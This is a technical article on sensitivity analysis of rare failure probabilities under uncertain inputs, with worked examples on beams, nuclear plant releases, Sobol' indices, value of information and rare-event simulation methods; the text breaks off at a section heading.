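# Sensitivity analysis of small failure probabilities when the inputs are uncertain

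## What a small failure probability depends on

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how the output of a mathematical model responds to its inputs. Engineers apply it to failure probabilities, where a failure probability is the probability that a system, modelled with random inputs, ends in a failure event such as a collapse, a flood or a reactor meltdown. These events are usually too rare to count, so analysts calculate the probability instead. The inputs to that calculation are also uncertain, and analysts want to know which ones the result depends on most. The methods come from structural and nuclear engineering, where many inputs are based on measurements. Some models of AI misuse have the same form but rely on elicited inputs, which are numbers that experts supply under a set procedure.

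The best-known early calculation of a catastrophe's probability is the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC counts it as the first full-scope use of what it now calls probabilistic risk assessment. A team under Norman Rasmussen of MIT estimated the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. American commercial reactors of the relevant type had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt, but this was almost no evidence about a probability that small. If the true rate had been a hundred times higher, the chance of no melts in 200 reactor-years would still have been about 37%.

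The team estimated accident probabilities by using event trees to lay out what could follow an initial fault, and fault trees to combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators into the probability that a whole safety system would fail. It put the uncertainty on its accident probabilities at roughly a factor of five either way. A later history, NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), says that data were limited and that the team's executive summary presented very low probabilities with more assurance than the calculations could support.

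### The probability as an average

A model takes inputs X₁, …, X_d and returns an output Y, and the system fails when Y exceeds a threshold t. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an electricity company that has to choose the height of a dyke. The river's flow rate is one of the inputs, the output is the flood level, and the threshold is the top of the dyke.

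The failure indicator Z is a variable equal to 1 when the system fails and 0 when it does not. Then

p = P(Y > t) = E[Z],

because the average of a long row of ones and zeros is simply the share of ones. The variance of Z is p(1 − p), which for small p is almost p itself. This small piece of bookkeeping turns a probability into the mean of a random variable, so that general tools for explaining means and variances apply to it. It also suggests the obvious way to estimate p: draw the inputs at random, run the model and count failures. At p = 10⁻⁶ a million runs produce one failure on average, which is why analysts turn to rare-event simulation, a family of methods that steer the runs towards failure.

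### Variability and lack of knowledge

Take a beam under a load. Its strength varies with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, the load varies with mean 20 and standard deviation 4, both follow normal distributions, and the two are independent. The beam fails when the load exceeds the strength. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, use these figures, and the answer has a closed form:

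p = Φ(−(50 − 20) / √(10² + 4²)) = Φ(−2.785) ≈ 0.0027,

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. That is about 1 in 370.

The calculation accounts only for variability, or aleatory uncertainty, which is variation in an input from one case to the next. One beam is stronger than its neighbour, one winter brings more snow than another, and more study does not remove these differences. The mean strength, taken as 50, is a single fixed number that nobody knows exactly. Uncertainty about such a number is lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, which evidence can reduce. An engineer who has broken ten specimens knows the mean strength with a standard error of 10/√10, about 3.2. Breaking a thousand would reduce the standard error to about 0.3, but the strengths of individual beams would still vary with a standard deviation of about 10.

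Such means and standard deviations are distribution parameters, which fix the distribution of a varying input. The list θ contains the unknown parameters, and p(θ) is the conditional failure probability, meaning the failure probability at given values of those parameters. For example, p(θ) is 0.010 if the mean strength is 45 and 0.0006 if it is 55. The failure probability therefore varies by a factor of more than 17 as this one mean ranges from 10% below 50 to 10% above it.

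As Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub note in *A framework for global reliability sensitivity analysis in the presence of multi-uncertainty*, the conditional failure probability is therefore a random variable. Li and colleagues computed its distribution for the beam, giving all four parameters a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 20%. The average of p(θ) was 0.022, eight times the value for known parameters, and the central 95% of values ran from about 2 in 100 million to 0.16. They then added five invented measurements each of strength and load. The loads averaged 31, whereas the engineer had expected 20. The central 95% then ran from 0.004 to 0.24, a much narrower range in relative terms, but both ends were higher, so failure looked more likely.

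Whether an uncertainty is epistemic or aleatory is partly the modeller's choice. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, class an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and as aleatory if not. Chabridon (2020), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Management in Rare Event Probability Estimation*, likewise treats the split as more a modelling decision than a fact of nature. For example, soil strength varies across a region but is fixed at the site of a particular dam. A borehole there would go a long way towards revealing it, so whether the modeller treats it as variability depends on whether anyone is going to drill one.

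### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Lemaître and colleagues talked with practitioners and identified three different things that engineers want from a sensitivity analysis of a failure. The beam example shows how much the answers can differ.

**Which varying input contributes most to failures?** Here the engineer treats the distributions as known. The most likely combination at which the beam just gives way has strength and load both at about 24. There, the strength is 26 below its mean and the load is only 4 above its mean, so failures come mostly from weak beams. Cutting the standard deviation of the strength by a fifth therefore lowers p from 0.0027 to 0.0004, while the same proportional cut for the load lowers it only to 0.0021.

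**Which unknown parameter makes the estimate uncertain?** This depends on what people have already measured. Suppose thousands of tests have pinned down the distribution of strength, but the load record is short and the mean load could be anything from 15 to 25. Then p(θ) ranges from 0.0006 to 0.010, entirely because the mean load is uncertain. Weak beams still cause most of the failures, but the engineer would need a longer load record to narrow this range, because breaking more beams would reveal nothing useful about p.

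The estimate depends on the assumed shape of the input distributions. Suppose the two normal distributions are replaced with lognormal ones, which are skewed to the right and never go below zero. With the same means and standard deviations, the failure probability falls to 0.0005, a fifth of what it was. A few dozen measurements could easily be too few to tell the two shapes apart, because most measurements fall near the middle of a distribution and this beam's failures come from the tails.

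An analyst can answer one of these questions correctly and still mislead a reader who had another in mind. For the beam, "strength is the most important input" correctly answers the first question, but it is the wrong answer to the second if the analyst's main gap in knowledge is the load, because the load record is short.

### Local and global analysis

Local sensitivity analysis uses the partial derivatives of the failure probability with respect to the distribution parameters, evaluated only at their nominal values (Papaioannou and Straub, 2021, *Variance-based reliability sensitivity analysis and the FORM α-factors*). For the beam, the derivative with respect to mean strength is about −0.00077, so increasing mean strength by one unit lowers p by about 0.00077. This is enough information for an engineer making a small design change.

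The same straight line is inaccurate over a wide range. Extended five units in one direction, it gives a failure probability of −0.0012, which is impossible; the true value is 0.0006. Five units in the other direction, it gives 0.0065, while the true value is 0.010. Failure probabilities curve sharply as their parameters change, and when there is little evidence, the plausible values of a parameter may span the region where this curvature makes the line inaccurate.

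In a global analysis, the inputs range over their whole distributions and the analyst averages their effects. This requires many more model runs, or a clever way to reuse old ones. The resulting ranking of inputs is only as good as the distributions chosen for them. *Reliability sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (Papaioannou, 2022) lists another approach alongside these two, which measures an input's importance by how much reducing its uncertainty would affect the quality of an engineering decision.

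### The Sobol' indices

The standard global sensitivity measures, named after the Russian mathematician I. M. Sobol', divide the variance of the output among the inputs and their combinations. They rest on a theorem in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (Sobol', 1990), a Russian paper usually cited in its 1993 English version. The theorem splits a function into a sum of a constant, one piece for each input alone, one for each pair of inputs, and so on for larger groups. When the inputs are independent, the pieces are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. Dividing each piece's variance by the total gives what Sobol' (2001) calls global sensitivity indices, which are never negative and sum to 1.

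Two summaries of these shares do most of the work. The first-order index is the share of the output's variance that one input explains on its own:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

The formula reads from the inside out. Fix Xᵢ at some value and average Y over everything else. Repeat for other values of Xᵢ, and see how much the average moves. The total-effect index is the share of variance that involves the input at all, alone or in interaction with others. With X₋ᵢ standing for every input except Xᵢ,

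Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y) = 1 − Var(E[Y | X₋ᵢ]) / Var(Y).

This time the analyst fixes all the other inputs, measures the variance that remains, and averages that over the values the others might take.

For an example small enough to work out by hand, let Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₁X₂, where the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

- The three terms are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so Var(Y) = 3.
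- With X₁ fixed, the terms containing X₂ average to zero, so E[Y | X₁] = X₁. Its variance is 1, and S₁ = 1/3.
- With X₂ fixed, Y = X₂ + (1 + X₂)X₁, whose variance is (1 + X₂)². That averages to 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so T₁ = 2/3.

By symmetry, X₂ has the same indices. The first-order indices sum to 2/3, and the remaining 1/3 is due to the interaction X₁X₂. The total effects sum to 4/3 because each includes that interaction in full.

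Without the first two terms, the model is Y = X₁X₂. Both first-order indices are then 0 and both total effects are 1, which is the largest possible gap between the two indices. An analyst who looked only at first-order indices would conclude that neither input mattered.

Papaioannou and Straub use a large first-order index to identify inputs worth learning about, since the index equals the expected fractional reduction in variance from learning an input's value. They use a total effect near zero to identify inputs that the analyst can safely fix at a constant. The same formulas apply to failure when Z replaces Y. The first-order index becomes Var(P(failure | Xᵢ)) / (p(1 − p)), which measures how much the probability of failure changes as Xᵢ varies.

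All of this assumes independent inputs, but real inputs are often correlated. Storms, for example, bring high wind and high water together. Take Y = X₁ + X₂ with jointly normal inputs of variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Each first-order index is 0.9 and each total effect is 0.1, so the shares "explained alone" add up to 180%, and each input appears to contribute nine times more alone than in total. This happens because knowing X₁ reveals most of X₂, so the first-order index for X₁ also counts the effect of X₂. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) warn in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* that under dependence the indices can no longer be read as percentages of variance. They instead use Shapley effects, a rule from game theory that averages what an input adds over every order in which the inputs could be added. These shares sum to 1 even when the inputs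 are dependent.

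## Choosing the quantity and the scale to analyse

For a rare failure, the analyst can compute Sobol' indices for the failure indicator Z, the conditional failure probability p(θ) or the logarithm of p(θ), or can average p(θ) over the unknown parameters to get a single number. This choice greatly changes the size of the indices and sometimes the ranking of the inputs.

Suppose a plant releases radioactivity in a given year if a fault occurs, the safety system fails to stop it, and the containment then leaks. The conditional failure probability is P = F₁F₂F₃, where the factors are the probabilities of these three steps, each given the ones before. (Some estimates of AI catastrophe multiply survey answers in the same way.) Each factor is a fixed number that nobody knows exactly, so the analyst describes the factors by independent lognormal distributions with medians 0.1, 0.02 and 0.005. The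 standard deviations of their natural logarithms (log standard deviations) are σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.8 and σ₃ = 1.2. With σ₃ = 1.2, F₃ has about a two-thirds chance of lying within a factor of 3.3 of its median. The medians and standard deviations are invented.

### Logarithms and plain probabilities

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln P = ln F₁ + ln F₂ + ln F₃, and the variances of independent terms add:

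s² = 0.25 + 0.64 + 1.44 = 2.33.

So P is also lognormal, with median 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 1 in 100,000 and log standard deviation s = √2.33 ≈ 1.53. Each factor's share of the log variance is σᵢ²/s². The factors do not interact on the log scale, so their first-order and total-effect indices are equal.

The plain scale needs one fact about lognormal variables: the mean of F² is exp(σ²) times the square of the mean of F. Write μ for the mean of P. Then

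- Var(P) = μ²(exp(s²) − 1).
- With Fᵢ fixed, the average of P is μFᵢ/E[Fᵢ], and its variance is μ²(exp(σᵢ²) − 1).
- With every factor except Fᵢ fixed, the average of P has variance μ²(exp(s² − σᵢ²) − 1).

Putting these into the definitions of the two indices gives

Sᵢ = (exp(σᵢ²) − 1) / (exp(s²) − 1),

Tᵢ = 1 − (exp(s² − σᵢ²) − 1) / (exp(s²) − 1).

| Factor | Share on the log scale | First-order index, plain scale | Total-effect index, plain scale |
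|---|---|---|---|
| F₁, fault occurs | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| F₂, safety system fails | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| F₃, containment leaks | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

The factors rank in the same order in every column, but the values differ greatly between columns. The order must be the same for a product of independent lognormal factors because each formula increases with σᵢ. On the plain scale, the first-order indices add up to only 0.47, and interactions account for the other 0.53. For example, a high value of F₃ adds little to P when the other two factors are low and a lot when they are high.

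With other distributions the order can reverse. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new safeguard divides the failure probability by 1,000, and a 90% chance that it does nothing. Independently, there is a 50% chance that the hazard is ten times worse than assumed. On the log scale, the safeguard accounts for 76% of the variance and the hazard for 24%. On the plain scale, the safeguard's first-order index is 0.13 and the hazard's is 0.78. The log scale gives great weight to the possibility that a small probability is actually far smaller, even though this possibility hardly affects the expected number of accidents.

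Ehre and colleagues chose the logarithm because they wanted to explain changes in the order of magnitude of the failure probability. The logarithm is also a smoother function, so it is easier to fit with a surrogate model, which is a fast approximation built from a limited number of runs of the original model. The log scale suits an analyst who wants to know which study would most narrow an estimate that might be wrong by a factor of 100. Here the central 90% of values for P ranges from about 8 in 10 million to 1.2 in 10,000, a ratio of about 150. Learning F₃ exactly would cut that ratio to about 22. The log scale can't be used if p(θ) can be exactly zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

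The plain scale suits decisions in which harm is proportional to the probability, such as setting aside money for expected losses. However, a few high values dominate the variance. In the example, the top 5% of values account for 92% of the average of P². Merritt, Alexanderian and Gremaud (2021), in *Global sensitivity analysis of rare event probabilities*, tested the plain scale on a problem with ten distribution parameters, each uncertain by 10%. The coefficient of variation of the failure probability grew as they made the event rarer by moving the threshold outwards. They expect the same for rare events in general.

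Ehre and colleagues also proved that, for the unknown parameters, the first-order indices of the failure indicator equal those of p(θ) on the plain scale multiplied by a constant. The ranking is therefore the same, but the constant can be tiny. In the example it is 0.0003, so the index of F₃ falls from 0.35 to 0.0001. The index is this small because almost all the variance of Z comes from whether an accident happens to occur in a particular year, which knowing the three factors would barely help to predict, and not because F₃ is unimportant. The indicator is more useful for finding which varying inputs lead to failure. Its indices depend on the safety margin, whereas *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Structural Reliability Using Cliff Delta* (2024) shows that adding a constant to a structure's strength does not change the ordinary Sobol' indices of the output.

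### Mean and median against an acceptance limit

Averaging P over the unknown factors gives

μ = 10⁻⁵ × exp(2.33/2) ≈ 3.2 in 100,000.

Suppose the regulator's acceptance limit is 2 in 100,000. The median of P is half the limit and the mean is 60% above it, so the plant passes if the regulator uses the median and fails if it uses the mean. The distribution of P is the same either way, with a 32% chance that the true value exceeds the limit.

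The mean is a single number, so it has no variance to divide among the factors, but an analyst can calculate how much each factor's uncertainty raises it. Each factor's uncertainty multiplies the mean by exp(σᵢ²/2), which is 1.13, 1.38 and 2.05 for the three factors. Replacing F₃ with its median, as a "best estimate", would lower the mean to 1.6 in 100,000 and bring the plant within the limit, even though the analyst had learned nothing new about the containment.

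The argument for using the mean is that someone who must decide about this plant, knowing only the distributions above, should put the chance of a release this year at 3.2 in 100,000, because that is the average of P over its possible values. A regulator who licensed many unrelated plants on similar, well-calibrated estimates should expect releases at that rate, not a third of it. McGuire, Cornell and Toro (2005), in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*, conclude that the mean is always preferable to a fractile such as the median when a decision needs a single number for earthquake hazard. They add that safety goals and cost-benefit analysis already use the mean.

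Another argument is that the line between variability and lack of knowledge is partly the modeller's choice. A panel reviewing earthquake hazard methods pointed out, in National Academies Press' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, that moving this line changes the median and every other fractile but not the mean. Suppose the modeller decides that F₃ varies from one accident to the next, with the same distribution as before. The conditional failure probability then averages over F₃. The mean is still 3.2 in 100,000, but the median rises from 1 to 2.05 in 100,000. The plant now fails on the median too, although neither the plant nor anyone's knowledge of it has changed.

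It would be better to report the mean, along with how far it moves under other plausible tails, than to report the median. The median is stable because it ignores how bad the bad cases are, and those cases account for much of the expected harm. Still, supporters of the median have a serious objection to the mean, which is that it depends heavily on the tail. If the log standard deviation of F₃ were 1.6 instead of 1.2, the median would not move, while the mean would rise to 5.6 in 100,000. The top 5% of values account for 45% of the mean, and analysts usually have the least evidence about these values, so two competent analysts could easily disagree about them.

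The current mean may also be an inadequate basis for a decision. The National Academies Press panel accepted it as the sole basis if it will stay roughly constant over the life of a project. But new evidence that raises the mean may force the owner into an expensive refit, while evidence that lowers it saves little. In the example, learning F₃ has a 58% chance of bringing the mean below the limit and a 5% chance of raising it above 1.1 in 10,000. An owner who expects a study of F₃ within a few years has reason to build in some margin now.

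US nuclear regulation uses the mean. NRC (1997) describes draft guidelines of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactivity, both to be compared with mean estimates. NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, a guide for plants that want to change their licence conditions, applies these figures to total risk and adds guidelines for increases. It allows an increase in core damage frequency of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year only if the plant can reasonably show that its total is below 1 in 10,000. NRC would not normally consider a larger increase. The guide deliberately leaves the boundaries imprecise and calls for closer review near them, because the models are too approximate to justify a decision based on the numbers alone.

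The same guide warns that sampling a shared unknown separately for each component gives the wrong mean. If two identical pumps share one unknown failure probability, each simulation run must give both pumps the same value. Drawing the values separately treats the uncertainties about the two pumps as independent. For a lognormal failure probability with log standard deviation 1.2, this would understate the mean probability that both fail by a factor of exp(1.44), or about 4.2.

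Limits, and how binding they are, vary between countries. Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026), in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, found that 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year is a common benchmark for core damage. Swiss law sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 for existing plants and an objective of 1 in 100,000. The Dutch limit is 1 in a million. The regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria.

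### The value of learning an input

Papaioannou and Straub, as described earlier, use a large first-order index to pick out inputs worth learning about. But if the aim is a better decision, what matters is whether the new knowledge could change it. The value of information measures this directly. Let L(a) be the loss from taking action a, which depends on the uncertain inputs. The expected value of learning input Xᵢ exactly is

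Vᵢ = minₐ E[L(a)] − E[ minₐ E[L(a) | Xᵢ] ].

The left-hand term is the expected loss from the action that is best given present knowledge. The right-hand term is the expected loss if the decision-maker learns Xᵢ before choosing. Vᵢ is never negative, and no study of Xᵢ alone can be worth more than Vᵢ.

*Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou, 2021) derives Vᵢ, the value of learning Xᵢ, for a choice between accepting a system as it is and upgrading it. Accepting costs c_F if the system fails. Upgrading costs c_r and is assumed to make the failure probability negligible. It is better to accept if the failure probability is below t = c_r/c_F and to upgrade if it is above. Learning Xᵢ has value only when it moves the probability across t, and the gain is then c_F times the distance between the updated probability and t. Vᵢ is the average gain over the distribution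 of Xᵢ, counting the gain as zero where the decision does not change.

For the plant, let a release cost €10 billion and an upgrade €200,000 per year of operation, so that t is 2 in 100,000, the same as the limit. Accepting has an expected cost of about €320,000 a year, so the owner should upgrade. Learning Fᵢ would turn the mean of P into μFᵢ/E[Fᵢ], and the average gain has a closed form:

Vᵢ = c_F [ t Φ(uᵢ) − μ Φ(uᵢ − σᵢ) ], with uᵢ = (ln(t/μ) + σᵢ²/2) / σᵢ.

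Here Φ(uᵢ) is the probability that the owner switches to accepting the plant as it is. After learning F₃, the owner switches if its true value is below 0.0064, which has probability 0.58, and V₃ is about €65,000 per year of operation. V₂ is €33,000 per year and V₁ is €12,000. Learning all three factors is worth €90,000 per year, less than the sum of the separate values, because one factor is often enough to determine the decision. A €100,000 study that removed all uncertainty about F₃ would therefore be worth buying if the plant had two more years to run, but not if it had only one.

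If the upgrade instead costs €10 million per year of operation, t rises to 1 in 1,000. The owner should then accept the plant, and almost nothing anyone could learn would change that decision. V₃ drops to about €1,100 a year, V₂ to about €2 and V₁ to practically nothing, even though F₃ still accounts for 62% of the log variance.

The ranking of the inputs can also change with the threshold t. Straub and colleagues analysed a short column with a failure probability of 0.0094, carrying an axial load and two bending moments. With t at 0.001, the axial load was the least valuable of the four inputs to learn, with 8% of the summed values. With t at 0.1, it came second, with 28%. The two decisions depend on opposite tails of the inputs, because at the lower threshold the engineer would already be planning a repair and would cancel it only on evidence that the column was unusually safe, while at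 the higher one the engineer would start a repair only on evidence of unusual danger.

Straub and colleagues show that when the decision is to report one number and the loss is the squared error, the first-order Sobol' index equals the value of learning an input as a fraction of the value of learning all the inputs. The best number to report is the mean of P on the plain scale, or the median on the log scale if P is lognormal. Using a Sobol' index to choose what to study therefore implicitly assumes squared-error loss on the chosen scale.

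An input can have a large first-order index and still have no information value. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) compared three candidate sites for a Swiss nuclear waste repository by the probability that erosion exposes the waste within a million years. The rate at which the rock is rising had a large first-order index at every site, but its information value was zero because faster uplift raises the probability at all three sites without changing which one is safest. Erosion was only one of 13 criteria in the actual selection, so the result does not show that the choice of site was beyond doubt.

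Their other case was a proposed flood basin on the Danube, with an expected net benefit of €6.8 million at a discount rate of 2%. Indirect damage had a first-order Sobol' index of 0.34, and learning its true value was worth up to €215,000. At a discount rate of 1%, the expected net benefit rose to €27.7 million and the information values fell to practically zero, while the Sobol' indices stayed the same. These figures come from an intermediate version of the model.

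An input can also matter to a decision without affecting the chosen option. In an invented example, Straub and colleagues compare three protection systems costing €13, €15 and €17 million, and choose the middle one because it has the lowest expected total cost. Learning the strength of the €13 million system is worth the most, €459,000, because that system might prove good enough. Learning the strength of the chosen system is worth only €81,000. An analysis of the chosen system's losses would have given the cheaper system's strength a sensitivity index of zero.

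In the same example, knowing the highest future load in advance would be worth €1.88 million, but the load varies randomly, so no study can reveal it. Straub and colleagues therefore recommend averaging over such variability first and valuing only information that someone could obtain. For a failure, this means analysing p(θ) rather than the failure indicator.

A fixed regulatory limit can make the calculated value of information negative. If the estimate is just below the limit, an owner may prefer not to investigate, since an estimate above it would force a costly repair. The 2021 paper suggests avoiding this by setting t equal to the limit, as in the plant example, or by leaving the limit out. If nobody has a particular decision in mind, it suggests reporting the values over a range of t, so that readers can see where the ranking changes.

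## Estimating the probability with few simulated failures

For the beam and the plant, a formula gave the failure probability directly. For most real systems, the analyst has only a computer model that takes one set of inputs at a time and shows whether the system fails, and must estimate the probability from a limited number of runs. The same runs usually supply the failure samples, which are simulated inputs that lead to failure and follow the same distribution as the inputs in real failures. A sensitivity analysis can use these samples to find which inputs take unusual values when the system fails.

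Plain Monte Carlo simulation is the method, mentioned earlier, of counting failures among N random runs. The failure indicator has variance p(1 − p), so the share of runs that fail has variance p(1 − p)/N. Its coefficient of variation is

δ = √((1 − p) / (Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np), which gives N ≈ 1/(pδ²).

Estimating a failure probability of p = 10⁻⁶ with an error of δ = 10% requires N = 100 million runs. The expected number of failures is Np, so a 10% error requires about 100 simulated failures however rare failure is. *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* (Liu, Wang and Wang, 2025) uses a power-grid model that takes about 1.5 seconds per run. At that speed, 100 million runs would take nearly five years, and estimating p(θ) at a thousand parameter values would take a thousand times as long.

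The formula for δ does not include the number of inputs or the shape of the failure region, and Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, consider this the main strength of plain Monte Carlo. The method works equally well with two inputs or two thousand, and analysts often use it to check other methods. Faster methods need fewer runs because they use information about where failures occur, but they can give badly wrong estimates when that information is incomplete.

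### The most probable failure point

The first-order reliability method needs the fewest runs. Lemaître and colleagues describe it in four steps, which the beam from the first section can illustrate:

1. Transform the inputs into independent standard normal variables. For the beam these are U₁ = (strength − 50)/10 and U₂ = (load − 20)/4, and the beam fails when 10U₁ − 4U₂ is below −30.
2. Search for the failure point closest to the origin, known as the design point. The standard normal density depends only on distance from the origin, so this is also the most probable failure point. For the beam it is the combination given earlier, with strength and load both at about 24, which becomes U₁ = −2.59 and U₂ = 1.03.
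3. Replace the boundary of the failure region with a flat surface through that point.
4. Calculate the probability beyond the flat surface, which is Φ(−β), where β is the distance from the origin to the design point. Here β = 2.785, which gives 0.0027 again.

The beam's boundary is a straight line, so the answer is exact. For other systems it is an approximation, and *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) treats the method as a linear surrogate model fitted at a single point.

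The method produces the design point and its direction from the origin, but no failure samples. The squares of the direction's components sum to 1, and engineers interpret them as importance factors. For the beam, these factors are 0.86 for strength and 0.14 for load.

A system with two standard normal inputs that fails when |U₁U₂| exceeds 12 has four failure regions, one in each quadrant, each with its own design point at a distance of 4.90 from the origin. A search finds one of the four and gives an estimate of Φ(−4.90), or about 0.48 in a million. The true value is about 1.3 in a million, nearly three times as high. Multiplying the estimate by four would overshoot by more than 40%, because each boundary curves away from the flat surface used to approximate it. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) warns that the importance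 factors may also be inadequate when there are several design points or strongly curved boundaries.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the inputs from a different distribution, under which failure is common, and corrects for the change with weights. Write f for the true density of the inputs and q for the density the analyst samples from. The procedure is:

1. Draw N sets of inputs from q and run the model on each.
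2. Give each draw u the weight w(u) = f(u)/q(u), which is small where q produces a value more often than f would.
3. Add up the weights of the draws that fail, and divide by N.

The average of this estimate is exactly p, provided that q can produce every failure that f can.

Take one standard normal input and a system that fails when it exceeds 4.265, which has probability 1 in 100,000. Plain Monte Carlo needs 10 million runs for a 10% error. Suppose the analyst instead draws from a normal distribution with mean b = 4.265 and standard deviation 1. About half the draws now fail, and a draw exactly at the boundary has a weight of about 0.0001. The average of the squared weights, counting draws that do not fail as zero, has a closed form:

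E[Zw²] = exp(b²) Φ(−2b) ≈ 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 5.8p².

The variance of the estimate is therefore (5.8 − 1)p²/N, and a 10% error takes about 480 draws.

Afterwards the analyst has about 240 failing draws. Extreme failures are overrepresented among them because q produces them too often, but the weights correct for this in any average. A common way to measure the information in the weighted draws is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 83, so for a sensitivity analysis the 240 draws carry roughly as much information as 83 unweighted failing draws.

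The ideal q is the distribution of the inputs given failure, because every weight would then equal p and a single draw would give p exactly. Constructing this density requires already knowing p, so analysts approximate it, for example by centring q on the design point or by adjusting q in rounds to fit the failures found so far.

The weights become unstable when q is in the wrong place. If q is centred at 8 instead of 4.265, almost every draw fails, but only about 1 in 800 lands between 4.265 and 5, where 97% of the true failure probability lies. With 480 draws, there is a 55% chance that none lands there, in which case the estimate averages about 3% of the true value. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 436,000 draws.

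Beck and Zuev also found that a sampler that worked well with 10 inputs strongly underestimated the probability as the number of inputs approached 100. A good q is harder to construct with more inputs because there are more directions in which it can miss the important failures.

### Subset simulation and multilevel splitting

Subset simulation needs no advance knowledge of where the failures are. It works through a series of nested events F₁, F₂, …, each of which contains the next, and ends at the failure event F. The failure probability is then a product of probabilities that are each large enough to estimate:

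p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | F_L).

The nested events are simply lower thresholds. A flood that overtops a dyke, for instance, must first pass every mark below the top. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, sets out the algorithm. With 1,000 samples per level and a level probability of 0.1, it runs as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 sets of inputs at random, run the model and sort the outputs. Set the first threshold halfway between the 100th and 101st highest, so that a tenth of the samples exceed it.
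2. Use those 100 samples as seeds. From each seed, generate a Markov chain, which is a sequence in which each sample is a random modification of the one before, until there are again 1,000 samples above the threshold.
3. Set the next threshold so that a tenth of the new samples exceed it, and repeat.
4. Stop when at least a tenth of the samples at some level are real failures. Multiply the share that fail by 0.1 for each threshold passed on the way.

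Each step of the chain proposes a small random change to every input. It accepts a change that makes that input's value more probable, and accepts other changes with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old. The model then runs on the resulting inputs. If the output is still above the current threshold, the new inputs become the next sample. Otherwise, the chain repeats the old sample. This rule preserves the distribution of the inputs conditional on the output being above the threshold.

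A smaller level probability means fewer levels but more samples at each. The usual value is 0.1, and Merritt and colleagues report that efficiency hardly changes between 0.1 and 0.3. Their formula gives seven levels for a failure probability of one in a million. Six factors of 0.1 already multiply to one in a million, so the seventh factor is close to 1, and in practice the simulation may stop after six levels. Seven levels take 6,400 model runs, because the samples that seed each new level have already been run.

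Those 6,400 runs would not give a 10% error. Successive samples in a chain resemble each other, so they hold less information than independent ones. Beck and Zuev give an approximate error formula, which for a level probability of 0.1 and typical correlation becomes

δ² ≈ 36 (log₁₀ p)² / N.

For a failure probability of one in a million, 6,400 runs give a coefficient of variation of about 45%, and reducing it to 10% takes about 130,000 runs. Plain Monte Carlo needs nearly 800 times as many runs to reach 10%, and the difference grows as failure becomes rarer. In one of Zuev's examples, the true probability was 1 in 10 billion, and a single analysis with 9,100 runs estimated it at 1.58 in 10 billion. Plain Monte Carlo with as many runs would almost certainly have returned zero.

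Adaptive multilevel splitting applies the same idea in smaller steps. In *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) describe a population of n samples. Each step replaces the k samples furthest from failure with k new draws from beyond the level just passed. They proved that the estimate is unbiased for any k if the replacements are exact, independent draws. A result in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) gives a coefficient of variation close to √(ln(1/p)/n) in that ideal case when n is large. For a failure probability p of one in a million, a 10% coefficient of variation then requires about 1,400 samples and 19,000 replacements. In practice, replacements come from Markov chains, and each may take several model runs.

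When a system develops over time, an analyst can instead copy a simulated history when it crosses a level and continue each copy with fresh randomness. Researchers have adapted this kind of splitting to language models, which generate text one piece at a time. Beck and Zuev note that copying histories cannot handle unknown model parameters, because every copy must keep the parameter values of the original. An analyst who is uncertain about the parameters can use the Markov-chain version.

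Subset simulation leaves behind a large stock of failure samples with equal weights, as well as samples at every level on the way. Liu and colleagues used it to study a small power grid with three uncertain loads and two uncertain wind speeds. The failure event was a loss of stability after a short circuit. They repeated each method 100 times, with about 3,700 runs each time:

| Method | Average estimate | Coefficient of variation | Average number of failures |
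|---|---|---|---|
| Subset simulation | 0.00049 | 33% | 489 |
| Plain Monte Carlo | 0.00044 | 69% | 1.6 |

Of the 100 plain Monte Carlo analyses, 22 found no failures. The difference in accuracy is modest, but the difference in the number of failures determines whether a sensitivity analysis is possible, because one or two failures are too few to rank five inputs. The 489 failures are correlated, and with the typical correlation in Beck and Zuev's formula they would be equivalent to roughly 120 independent ones. That was enough for Liu and colleagues to see that most instabilities occurred when one load was unusually low. They checked this on a separate set of 100,000 plain Monte Carlo runs, 48 of which had failed. Raising that load to at least 85 megawatts left one failure, while similar changes to the other two loads left 42 and 44.

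### Missed failure regions

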